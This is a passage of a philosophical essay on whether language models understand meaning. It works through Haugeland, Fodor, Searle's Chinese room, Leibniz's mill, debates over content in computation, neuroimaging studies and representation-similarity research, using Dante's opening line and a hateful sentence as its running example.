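The rule could be changed so that the program adds P when it finds "if P then Q" and Q. From the true sentences "if Dante was born in Rome then Dante was born in Italy" and "Dante was born in Italy", the program then derives "Dante was born in Rome", which is false because he was born in Florence. The original rule ignores content just as much as this one does, so ignoring content can't explain the error. Logicians adopted the original rule because they knew what "if" means and checked that the rule fits that meaning.

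Haugeland (1981) states the general point in *Semantic Engines*: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax here means the formal side of a system. A semantic engine is a machine for which this motto holds, and Haugeland takes the term from Daniel Dennett. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins describes a simple one, an adding machine, using a picture based on London's Tower Bridge. The lower span represents what the mechanism does, turning a series of button presses into a display. The upper span represents addition, which turns a pair of numbers into their sum. The towers represent the interpretation, which connects buttons and displays with numbers. The mechanism works entirely on the lower span, but its designer has arranged it so that the display always stands for the right sum.

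Haugeland warns that logic and mathematics are special cases. Their rules only need to preserve truth, whereas a good contribution to a conversation must also be relevant, worth saying and suited to the occasion, and nobody has a list of formal rules that guarantee this. Nothing guarantees it for a language model either. So the logic example shows that content-blind steps can produce results that fit what the symbols mean, but leaves open whether a model's steps do.

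He also answers the objection that a computer only shuffles ones and zeros. A single physical object can be several machines at once. It may manipulate bits at one level of description and play chess at another. He sees no reason to call the lower level the real one. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, finds a related ambiguity in the formality condition, which could be a claim about psychology or only about how some lower-level mechanism implements psychological processes. On the weaker, second reading, the laws of psychology could mention content without violating the condition.

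### One program for chess and for a war

Fodor's *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) contains an example that seems to help the sceptic more. Dennett writes in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991) that Fodor's target was artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics identifies the meaning of a sentence with the procedure a computer carries out in response to it.

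Fodor imagines one program for a game of chess and another that simulates the Six-Day War of 1967. A compiler translates each program into machine code, and by an unlikely coincidence the two translations could be identical. The computer would then go through the same states in the same order, whichever program it was running. One user would read the output as chess moves and the other as troop movements. If the procedure alone determined the meaning, the two outputs would have to mean the same thing. They don't, so something else must help determine what they are about.

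Such coincidences do occur among simple games. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another and removes the jumped peg. In a game Haugeland describes, the player moves 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral, between two baskets in groups of three. Every position and move in one game corresponds to a position and move in the other, though the games look unrelated.

Dante's line and the hateful sentence are different inputs that produce different runs. In Fodor's case of chess and war, the inputs have the same form, and one run has two interpretations. His case shows that a run does not determine what it is about, but not that texts with different contents produce the same run. It therefore does not follow that a machine which cannot tell chess from war cannot tell Dante from hate speech.

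A better parallel would be one text with two meanings. The word *gift* means a present in English and poison in German. A model that receives only this word goes through the same states whichever language the sender had in mind (ignoring the capital letter that German would require). But a person who saw the word alone couldn't tell which meaning was intended either, and a few words of English or German around it would help the person and change the model's activations.

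### Whether a model's states could all mean something else

Fodor's coincidence raises a more general worry that someone could perhaps reinterpret all of a trained model's states, so that the ones it computes for Dante's line were really about troop movements.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, given a suitable scheme of interpretation, a physical system implements every computation at once. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that few philosophers accept this today, and that most respond by restricting what counts as implementing a computation. Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, requires the system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure. Labelling each of a wall's molecular states with a step of a chess program does not make the wall run the program, because the wall would not have responded correctly to a different opening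 move. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop a similar account for neural networks. On such an account, activations can be paired with steps of a computation only if changing the activations has the effects that changing those steps would have.

These restrictions limit which computations a system performs, but the computation might still be about different things. Haugeland explores this with a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷" and "71÷92×", which are gibberish as ordinary arithmetic. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the machine's 15 symbols among themselves. One reassignment turns the strings into "9÷9=8" and similar falsehoods. Another turns them into "1+1=2" and "9=27÷3", and makes every other string in his sample true as well. This second reassignment also lets us predict what the machine will print.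 If a string begins "7401", that means "9−6=", so the next symbol should be "×", which stands for 3. Haugeland concludes that this interpretation is not arbitrary, because the alternatives mostly fail to make sense of what the machine prints.

More than one interpretation of a machine's symbols may fit. If a machine only adds, its sums stay true when every numeral stands for twice its usual number, since 2+3=5 becomes 4+6=10. This fails if the machine also multiplies, because 2×3=6 would become 4×6=12. The more relations an interpretation has to preserve, the fewer interpretations fit, and a language model's training text contains far more relations than a table of sums. In the review essay *Computation and its Connotations*, deontologistics notes that only the relative positions of word vectors matter in Word2Vec, an early program for computing them, and that networks that start from different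 random numbers tend to converge on the same relative positions. Someone who reinterpreted the vector for *love* as meaning "tax" would therefore have to reinterpret those for *kiss*, *marriage*, *jealousy* and thousands of other words to match.

Even relations among words can't exclude every alternative interpretation. Putnam showed how to pair each thing in the world with another thing, let every name stand for the partner of its usual bearer, and let every predicate apply to the partners of the things it usually describes. All sentences keep their truth values under this scheme, so no amount of text would reveal it. Haugeland has a second test that excludes such schemes for a machine with sensors. If a device produces a certain symbol whenever a rabbit runs past, it makes little sense to interpret the symbol as a report of a flaming giraffe. A text-only model is connected with rabbits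 only through people who saw them and wrote about them, and theories of how content is fixed differ on whether that is enough. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) reports the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's view that when symbols have no connection of their own to the world, their meaning is "parasitic" on their meaning for us.

Step 2 still fails. Putnam's scheme replaces every content with a different one, but two states that differed in content before will still differ afterwards. The scheme casts doubt on the claim that the model's state for Dante's line is about the middle of a life, but not on the claim that this state differs in content from the state for the hateful sentence.

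### Whether content helps to fix the computation

Fodor, Haugeland and Chalmers all assume that one can say which computation a system performs without mentioning content. Some philosophers deny this, usually with an example like this. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at a high or a low voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
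|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| low | high | high | false, true: true | true, false: false |
| high | low | high | true, false: true | false, true: false |
| high | high | high | true, true: true | false, false: false |

If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is. If low voltage means "true", the same gate computes AND. The gate itself fits both descriptions equally well.

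In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects the gate to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In one version, high voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, low voltage represents pressure, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. Although the gate is the same, OR explains the movement in the first version and AND explains it in the second. Shagrir infers that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends this semantic view at length but acknowledges that many philosophers have settled on the rival mechanistic account.

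The philosopher Frances Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that voltages and wiring already explain everything the arm does. An engineer who knows which voltage each sensor sends and how the gate responds does not need content to explain the movement. Egan accepts that people may describe the high voltage as representing pressure, but in *Computational models* (2010) she calls such descriptions a gloss on the computation. This seems right about the arm's movements, though it is less clear that it settles what to call the gate, since the wiring belongs to the arm and the sensors. Shagrir adds that the same ambiguity can recur for the whole system, including the sensors, and that some opponents of the semantic view then appeal to facts about the environment instead of content.

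Gualtiero Piccinini, the leading defender of the mechanistic account, thinks that computation does not need content. Computer scientists define a program by what it does to strings of symbols, and a machine can sort or reverse strings that mean nothing to anybody. A computer could play Haugeland's domino game perfectly, for example, even though the dominoes stand for nothing. If such machines compute, then computing does not require representing anything. Shagrir reports that Piccinini and others also deny that the choice between OR and AND belongs to the theory of the computation. On their view, the gate has only one computational description, in terms of high and low.

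A defender of the semantic view can reply that somebody must still decide which voltages count as the same symbol. Suppose a device has three levels of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If the engineer counts medium as low, the device computes AND (with high as "true"). If she counts medium as high, it computes OR. Describing the levels doesn't settle how to group them. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir nevertheless think that scientists can justify choosing one computational description of a cognitive system over others in the same way that they confirm physical hypotheses.

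Another argument for content does not depend on gates. In *Computation as Involving Content* (1999), a response to Frances Egan, Christopher Peacocke argued that psychologists often want to explain facts that already involve content, such as why someone sees an object as two metres away. An account that mentions only forms would explain why a certain inner pattern occurs, but not why the person sees the object at that distance rather than another. Tyler Burge argued similarly about theories of vision. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir attributes to Burge the claim that a change in content may alter a cognitive system's computational identity.

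Frances Egan's *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* holds that computational states explain states with content, and can do so because their identity does not depend on content. Otherwise, an explanation of how people come to see distances would assume part of what it has to explain. Heemskerk (2025) argues in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that in some areas of neuroscience, content meets Egan's criteria for explanatory relevance.

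Neither side's view supports step 2. If Piccinini and Frances Egan are right, computation can proceed without content, but Fodor accepted this and combined it with a theory on which thoughts have content. If Shagrir, Burge and Peacocke are right, content plays a part even in specifying what is computed.

### Whether content can make a difference to what happens

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call an inference much like step 2 the sensitivity argument. It starts from the common assumption that computations are not sensitive to content, and concludes that the content of people's thoughts is causally irrelevant to what they do. They argue that the conclusion does not follow even if the assumption is true, because one physical state can realise several formal descriptions, as the gate does. The voltages in the gate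 do not respond to content, but if content determines whether the gate serves as OR or as AND, it may still be part of the explanation of what the arm does. This will not convince anyone persuaded by Frances Egan's reply about the wiring.

Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, rejects the usual picture of digital computation as formal manipulation of syntax. He relies on an interventionist theory, in which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first, under suitable conditions, would change the second. Cummins's adding machine passes a simple test of this kind. When someone enters 2 and 3, the display represents 5. If the second number had been 4, the display would have represented 6. So changing what the input represents changes what the output represents.

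The obvious objection is that nobody can enter a different number without pressing a different button, and the button is what causes the result. A fair test would change the content and keep the form the same. Putnam devised such a case, which Fodor retells. On a distant planet, the liquid that people call "water" consists of some other substance, XYZ, and each person in Boston has a double there, identical down to the smallest particle. According to Putnam, the doubles' thoughts about what they call "water" are not about water, because water is H₂O. Yet despite this difference in content, their brains go through the same states as ours, and they reach for a glass with the same movements.

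The effects also differ if one describes them fully, as a defender of content can point out, because the doubles ask for XYZ and we ask for water. But this only adds the same difference in surroundings to the description of the effect. A comparison with temperature is more helpful. Nobody can heat a gas in a sealed container without changing the motion of its molecules, yet people rightly say that the higher temperature raised the pressure. Similarly, even if content cannot change without a change in form, it does not follow that content has no effect. The comparison is imperfect, since the temperature of a gas depends only on its molecules, whereas Putnam's case suggests that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The objection therefore succeeds where content differs but form does not. If two minorities in different countries had the same name, the hateful sentence could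 be about either, and a model that received only the sentence would go through the same states in both cases.

Some differences in meaning do leave a trace in the computation, including the difference between Dante's line and the hateful sentence. A trace alone is not enough, since a checksum also differs between the two passages. The computation has to vary with the meaning, and training can bring this about because it improves the model's predictions of what people wrote next. People follow a line of Dante with his next line, a translation or a commentary, and they follow an incitement against a minority with agreement, outrage or a moderator's warning, largely because of what the passages mean. To predict these continuations well, a model needs internal states that differ where the continuations differ, so its states can come to vary with meaning.

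Neither the training program nor the model takes any account of meaning. But the people who wrote the training text did, much as the logicians who devised the good rule of inference considered what "if" means. The logicians could also prove that their rule always preserves truth, whereas training comes with no such proof and reinforces any regularity in wording that improves the predictions, even if it has little to do with meaning.

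The part of step 2 that still holds is that each operation in the model ignores meaning. That doesn't show that differences in meaning have no effect on the process as a whole. It would show this only if meaning varied independently of form, as it does when the same program can represent either a chess game or the Six-Day War.

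## Whether a whole can understand if its parts do not

A whole can have properties that none of its parts has. Water is liquid although no single molecule is, and Dante's line is a hendecasyllable, a line of eleven syllables, although none of its syllables is one. Sceptics often conclude that a language model doesn't understand Dante because it only performs operations such as multiplication and addition, and none of these operations understands him. This is the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack.

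A whole can have some properties only if its parts have them. If no part of a clock contains copper, the clock contains no copper, however its parts fit together. The metre of a line of verse, by contrast, depends on how the syllables combine. If understanding were like copper, it would be sound to infer that a model does not understand because its individual operations do not. The inference fails if understanding can come from the way many simple processes are organised, and the argument about Dante and hate speech does not rule that out.

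The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* retells a 1961 Soviet short story, *The Game* by Anatoly Mickevich, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations with binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. He may be right, but the students' ignorance of Portuguese doesn't show it. The group translated a sentence that none of its members could translate, so it has at least one ability that they lack.

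### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines. A visitor to an enlarged language model would likewise see circuits multiplying and adding, and nothing that looked like a thought about being midway through life.

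Failing to see perception inside Leibniz's mill proves little by itself, because someone standing among the gears of an adding machine might not notice any addition. But Lodge argues in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* that the mill only illustrates Leibniz's argument, which relies on the principle that a thing's properties must be intelligible from its nature. Leibniz's opponents held that matter has only size, shape and motion, so if matter could perceive, these would have to explain perception.

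Scholars disagree about why Leibniz thought a machine's parts could not explain perception. Stewart Duncan thinks Leibniz expects readers to find such an explanation inconceivable. That argument would be weak, because Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that failing to conceive something does not prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. Lodge leans towards a reading based on unity, though he admits that section 17 never mentions it. Three sections earlier, Leibniz defines perception as a state that represents "a multitude in the unity". On this reading, a machine cannot perceive because it can always be divided and so is never a true unity. Leibniz then avoids the fallacy of composition, because he has a separate premise about what a perceiver must be.

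That premise rules out understanding in brains too. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see only nerve cells releasing chemicals onto one another. Leibniz could accept this because he did not think the perceiver was material. But anyone who believes that people understand Dante with their brains needs to explain why the premise rules out computers but not brains, which are just as divisible.

### Dante and abuse in the Chinese room

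John Searle replaced Leibniz's visitor with someone who does the machine's work himself and can report whether he understands it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle was responding to claims about question-answering programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale. The programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

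Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to others. He identifies the symbols only by shape. He does not know that one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He is also given stories and questions in English, which he understands and answers equally well.

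Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. If it were, anyone who ran a program for Chinese would understand Chinese. Searle argues that he could run the program without understanding Chinese, so the view is false. He does not conclude that machines cannot think, because he regards brains as machines. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says that large language models fatally undermine his argument. Their fluency alone can't do that, because Searle already grants that the program's answers are perfect.

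The room can also run a language model. Suppose the operator reads neither Italian nor English and has a rulebook in her own language. A clerk outside turns each passage into token numbers and passes them through the slot. The operator looks up each number in a ledger, copies out its row, and multiplies and adds. For the model of 7 billion weights in the earlier estimate, a passage of 12 tokens takes about 168 billion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep, she would need about 5,300 years to produce the first new token and about 440 more for each one after that.

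Eventually she sends out numbers that the clerk converts into *mi ritrovai per una selva oscura*, Dante's second line. For the other slip, the clerk might convert her numbers into a refusal to continue the abuse. She used the same rulebook for both slips and could not say which one contained the poem.

| In the room | In a language model |
|---|---|
| the operator | the processor that carries out the arithmetic |
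| the ledger and rulebook | the weights, and the program that applies them |
| the scratch paper | the activations |
| the numbers on the slips | the tokens |

The operator thus corresponds to the chip. The philosopher Georges Rey made the same point about Searle's original room, where the man is only the central processing unit. The same chip can run a language model and then a weather forecast, and hardly anyone who thinks that language models understand would say that the chip does. We should therefore expect the operator to be indifferent to what is on the slips whether or not the whole system understands. The numbers on her scratch paper are different for Dante and for the abuse, and we cannot tell from her indifference what those differences amount to.

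### If the operator memorised everything

According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

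This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. That is the earlier mistake in reverse, because it infers from a whole to its parts. Jack Copeland replies that parts of our brains solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one could not solve them. Likewise, a system inside the man's head might understand Chinese even if he did not.

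David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the program to a case of multiple personality. Cole's reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the answers would not be Searle's. Asked in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the man would give replies unrelated to his own height or breakfast. Similarly, the operator of the room that runs a language model might reply in Italian that one of the two passages is beautiful and the other vile. The opinions in that reply, if anyone holds them, are not hers, because if asked in her own language she would say that she had no idea what the passages were about.

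Searle anticipated the reply that one head could hold two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He says the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

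He is right that the systems reply gives no evidence that the room understands. But he claims to know that it doesn't, and his evidence is that the operator doesn't understand, which defenders of the reply accept. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that carrying out a procedure could create an understanding of which the person doing it is unaware. Many readers will share this intuition, but it may not be reliable. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine somebody who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He is making such waves, but he moves the magnet far too slowly for them to be visible. An operator who needs 440 years per token may be an equally poor guide to what the same program does on a fast machine.

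### Nerve cells and the two passages

A nerve cell fires a pulse when signals from other cells push its voltage past a threshold, and the pulse has much the same size and shape whatever set it off. This happens in the same way whether a person is reading Dante's line or a claim that a minority are vermin. People understand both passages, so a uniform mechanism at the lowest level does not rule out understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly applied the Chinese room argument to brains, pointing out that they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

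A nerve cell of any type follows its own mechanism without regard to what a text means. Reading Dante differs from reading abuse in which cells fire, when and how often. Brains are less uniform than chips, since they contain many types of nerve cell and some chemicals change how the cells respond, but no type is specific to poetry or to insults.

Instruments can detect some of these differences. In *Neural substrates of ambiguity and beauty in haiku poetry*, Hitsuwari and Nomura (2026) scanned 39 students in Japan with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of local brain activity. Each student read 48 haiku for six seconds apiece and rated their beauty from 1 to 4. An earlier group of 169 people had rated half of the poems as clear, such as "In June, how lovely the wind that blows", and half as ambiguous, such as "Simmered tofu: a faint light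 at the very end of life".

The clear poems produced more activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain, and in the left inferior parietal lobule, towards the back. The effect peaked at 0.77 standard deviations in both regions, which other studies link to memory and to combining meanings. The more beautiful a student found a poem, the more active the right visual cortex was (0.98 standard deviations at the peak), perhaps because beautiful poems evoke mental images.

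The students had already read the poems in another task, so the clear ones may simply have been more familiar. After the researchers controlled for beauty, the posterior cingulate effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried to predict from the pattern of brain activity whether a student was reading a clear or an ambiguous poem. They were right 52.6 per cent of the time using the parietal region and 50.9 per cent using the cingulate, where guessing would give 50. But according to the published coordinates, they tested spots about 27 and 38 millimetres from the peaks of the original effects, so the poor result may be weak evidence about those regions.

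Gao and Guo (2018), in *The Experience of Beauty of Chinese Poetry and Its Neural Substrates*, compared poetry with prose. They had 28 students read 25 passages of each. Poetry produced more activity in the insula on both sides of the brain and in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes associated with reward. Hitsuwari and Nomura found no link between beauty and the reward regions, so it remains unclear where the brain registers the beauty of a poem.

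Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum (2022) studied insults in an experiment reported in *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?*. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp and skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. According to ZME Science's *insults are processed by the brain like a mini slap*, 79 women received repeated insults ("Linda is horrible"), compliments ("Linda is impressive") and neutral statements ("Linda is Dutch").

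Insults produced a larger late positive potential, a change in voltage that appears several hundred milliseconds after a word. The effect did not depend on whom the insult was about, but it faded with repetition. Struiksma and colleagues conclude that words like "idiot" automatically grab attention as the brain retrieves them, however often they recur. Skin conductance was no higher for insults than for compliments. ScienceAlert's *spoken insults stir up more brain activity than compliments* notes that the experiment included only women, who faced insults from fictitious men in a laboratory. Calling Linda an idiot is also much milder than urging people to drive out a minority.

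None of these experiments compares Dante with hate speech, and their measurements aren't comparable with one another, because a scanner and scalp electrodes record different things. But all of them find differences in activity across large numbers of cells, while the mechanism in each cell stays the same. Similarly, a language model's activations differ from text to text while its operations stay the same. The recordings don't explain why people understand what they read, since a reader who knew no Japanese would presumably also show different activity for different haiku.

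### What the sceptic can add

Searle discussed something close to this comparison in 1980. Some of his critics imagined a program that simulates every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the computer does not understand the story, they asked, how can the speaker? Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, where each connection stands for a connection between nerve cells. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because they reproduce the whole formal pattern of the brain's activity but lack its causal power to produce understanding.

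Searle compares this power to photosynthesis, which no computer can carry out merely by simulating its steps. He considers it an empirical question whether some material other than brain tissue could have the same power. That is reasonable, but he never identifies the property of brain tissue that matters. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers that the relevant property appears to be the way the cells are connected, in patterns that process information correctly. Another psychologist, Zenon Pylyshyn, imagined surgeons replacing someone's nerve cells one by one with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. The person would keep talking as before, and Searle would apparently have to say that at some point the words stopped meaning anything to them. He could accept this, though it is hard to say when it would happen or how anyone could find out.

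Searle also warns against confusing a simulation with the thing simulated, since a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. But a program that simulates a calculator gives correct sums, and it would be odd to call those sums simulated. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. That person need not know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols are moves, yet an opponent who lost to the program would really have lost. The comparison with rain works only if understanding is more like getting wet than like playing chess. Searle thinks it is, because he holds that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that "4" means 4. But this repeats his original claim about programs, and the rainstorm adds no evidence for it.

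Other sceptics point to the body. In *On Large Language Models, aesthetic sense as knowledge*, which discusses the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, jarthurb argues that feeling is a kind of knowledge. On this view, someone who has never felt the anger of colonised people can't see how a house could be "arrogant", as Césaire calls some houses. jarthurb challenges readers to find ChatGPT's amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, and says that consciousness depends on physical structures and chemical processes that language models lack. Language models do lack an amygdala, but it follows that they can't understand Césaire, or the hateful sentence, only if understanding a feeling requires having felt it, or at least being conscious.

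A related response is to give the computer a body. Searle replied that if a robot had a camera and moving arms, the camera would only send more symbols to the man in the room, who would not know where they came from. Fodor agreed that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of connection between words and things, but denied that this rules out every other kind. They disagree about what connects symbols to the world, and would still disagree whether or not the robot used the same arithmetic for every text.

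All these replies add a premise to the argument about Dante and hate speech. A sceptic must claim that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, that a computer can only simulate it, or that it depends on a body and its feelings. Each claim may be true, but using the same arithmetic for Dante and hate speech doesn't support any of them. If engineers built a machine with one chip for poetry and a different chip for abuse, Searle and a sceptic who thinks understanding needs a body would each have the same objection as before.

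### Only linear algebra

The slogan that AI is "just linear algebra" is a short version of the fallacy of composition. Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, treats it as what Dennett called a deepity, a statement that is trivially true on one reading and false on a more ambitious one.

Even the trivial reading is slightly wrong, because a language model is mostly, but not entirely, matrix multiplication. If a model contained only linear operations, a single matrix could replace its 96 layers. In the toy network of two-word phrases, the matrix gives (2, 0) for "love stars" and (−2, 0) for "hate them", which are exact opposites. They would remain opposites after multiplication by any further matrices, but not after negative numbers are set to zero. A real model applies a similar function in every layer, and the powers of *e* in attention are not linear either.

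Romero compares this with calling a human brain a bunch of neurons firing. He also quotes the biologist Michael Levin, who answers programmers who use the slogan with "it's just linear algebra and you're just chemistry". Both descriptions may be accurate but incomplete. On the ambitious reading, "just" means that because a model works by matrix multiplication, no intelligence or understanding can arise in it. That claim needs an argument about what billions of simple operations can produce together, and the slogan does not contain one.

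Romero calls the ambitious reading false, but his reasoning supports only the weaker claim that it is unsupported. He argues that nobody knows what emerges when a trillion artificial neurons interact. If that is right, understanding might or might not emerge, and nobody is in a position to call the reading false.

### Spreadsheets and livers

The comparison with brains, which one might call the parity objection, has the same limit. It removes one argument against a language model's understanding but provides no evidence in favour of it. A spreadsheet adds up rent and food by the same arithmetic. It doesn't understand the household budget, but the uniform arithmetic is a bad reason for saying so, because people understand their budgets even though their nerve cells also work by uniform mechanisms. Liver cells also work by mechanisms that take no account of meaning, and a liver understands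 nothing, however many cells it has. The objection therefore applies equally to things that understand and things that don't.

Some of Searle's critics did offer evidence. They argued that we know other people understand Chinese only from what they say and do, so we should draw the same conclusion about a computer that says and does the same. Searle replied briefly that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. That reply is too quick, because how we know matters a great deal when we are unsure whether something understands at all. A better reason for caution is that a language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing. When a stranger explains Dante's line well, the best explanation is usually that they understand it, but a model that does so may be reproducing explanations that people wrote.

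## What similar or different representations show

Researchers can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. But comparing the activation vectors for Dante's line and the hateful sentence doesn't by itself show whether the model understands them. The vectors could be almost the same without the model confusing the two passages, or very different without it understanding both.

### How cosine similarity can mislead

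The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (1, 1) and (100, 100) have a similarity of 1.

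Suppose a model used only two numbers per vector, and its final vectors were (10, 1) for Dante's line and (10, −1) for the hateful sentence. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 100 and −1, which add up to 99. Each vector has a length of √101, so the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The shared 10 makes the similarity high even though the second number distinguishes the passages. Subtracting the vectors' average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1, the lowest possible score.

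Subtracting an average like this is called centring, and it can also mislead. If the average comes from only the two vectors being compared, the result is always −1 unless they are identical, because they lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. Even Dante's line and Longfellow's translation would then come out as exact opposites. The average should therefore come from a large collection of texts. Suppose the average of such a collection is (10, 0) and Longfellow's version has the vector (10, 2).

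| Pair | Raw similarity | After subtracting (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dante and Longfellow | 0.995 | 1 |
| Dante and the hateful sentence | 0.980 | −1 |
| Longfellow and the hateful sentence | 0.956 | −1 |

The raw scores are all close to 1, although the second numbers have the same sign in only one of the three pairs. The choice of collection also matters, because subtracting an average of only Italian poems would remove what Dante's line shares with Italian poetry, while subtracting an average of newspaper articles would not.

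Real activations have large components in common. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations in four models of 7 or 8 billion weights. In the middle layers, the similarity between a sentence and its translation rose above 0.8. According to the published graphs, translations scored at most about 0.25 higher than unrelated English and Chinese sentences, so the unrelated sentences must have scored above 0.5 in some layers. Two vectors of 4,096 random numbers, the size used in the smaller Llama models, would typically score within a few hundredths of zero.

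Some of this common component may come from the method, because Wu and colleagues put every sentence into a template and used the vector at the last token. They consider raw scores hard to interpret, so they test whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence.

A raw similarity of 0.98 between Dante and abuse would therefore not show that a model confuses them, because a later layer can use a small difference. In the example with two numbers, the layer only has to ignore the first number and multiply the second by 100, which gives 100 for Dante and −100 for the hateful sentence.

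### Whether Dante lies nearer to Longfellow or to Petrarch

Wu and colleagues take the term "semantic hub" from neuroscience, where it refers to a brain region thought to combine information from sight, hearing and the other senses. They hypothesize that a language model's middle layers put inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their language or format. In all four models, the representations of inputs with similar meanings were closer in those layers than those of unrelated pairs. They found a similar effect for pictures with their captions and sounds with their labels in models that accept such inputs, but the difference in similarity was only a few hundredths.

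They also took vectors from the middle of a model and applied the final step that turns a vector into token probabilities. When Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers gave Chinese words a higher probability even when the input was English. If this extends to Italian, Llama-3's middle layers might give *life* a higher probability than *vita* after *Nel mezzo del cammin di nostra*. The middle layers thus favour the model's main training language, but they still connect different wordings of the same thing.

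Wu and colleagues tested whether a sentence lies nearer to its translation than to unrelated text in the translation's language. They did not compare the translation with other text in the original language. Dante's line could therefore lie nearer to Longfellow's English translation than to an unrelated English sentence, but nearer still to other old Italian verse, such as Petrarch's *Voi ch'ascoltate in rime sparse il suono* ("You who hear in scattered rhymes the sound").

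The blog post *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* tests whether language models represent sentences more similarly when they share a meaning or when they share a language. It used 64 sentences, one on each of eight subjects in each of eight languages. The subjects included science, law and poetry, and the poetic sentence began "At dusk, the moon lays silver on the tide". In the first few layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, sentences in the same language had the most similar representations. From about layer 10 to layer 45, translations were closer to one another than to other sentences in the same language. Language mattered more again towards the end. Three other models showed the same pattern.

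| Pairs of sentences in Qwen3.5-27B | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 |
| Different content, same language | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different content, different languages | 1,568 | 0.829 |

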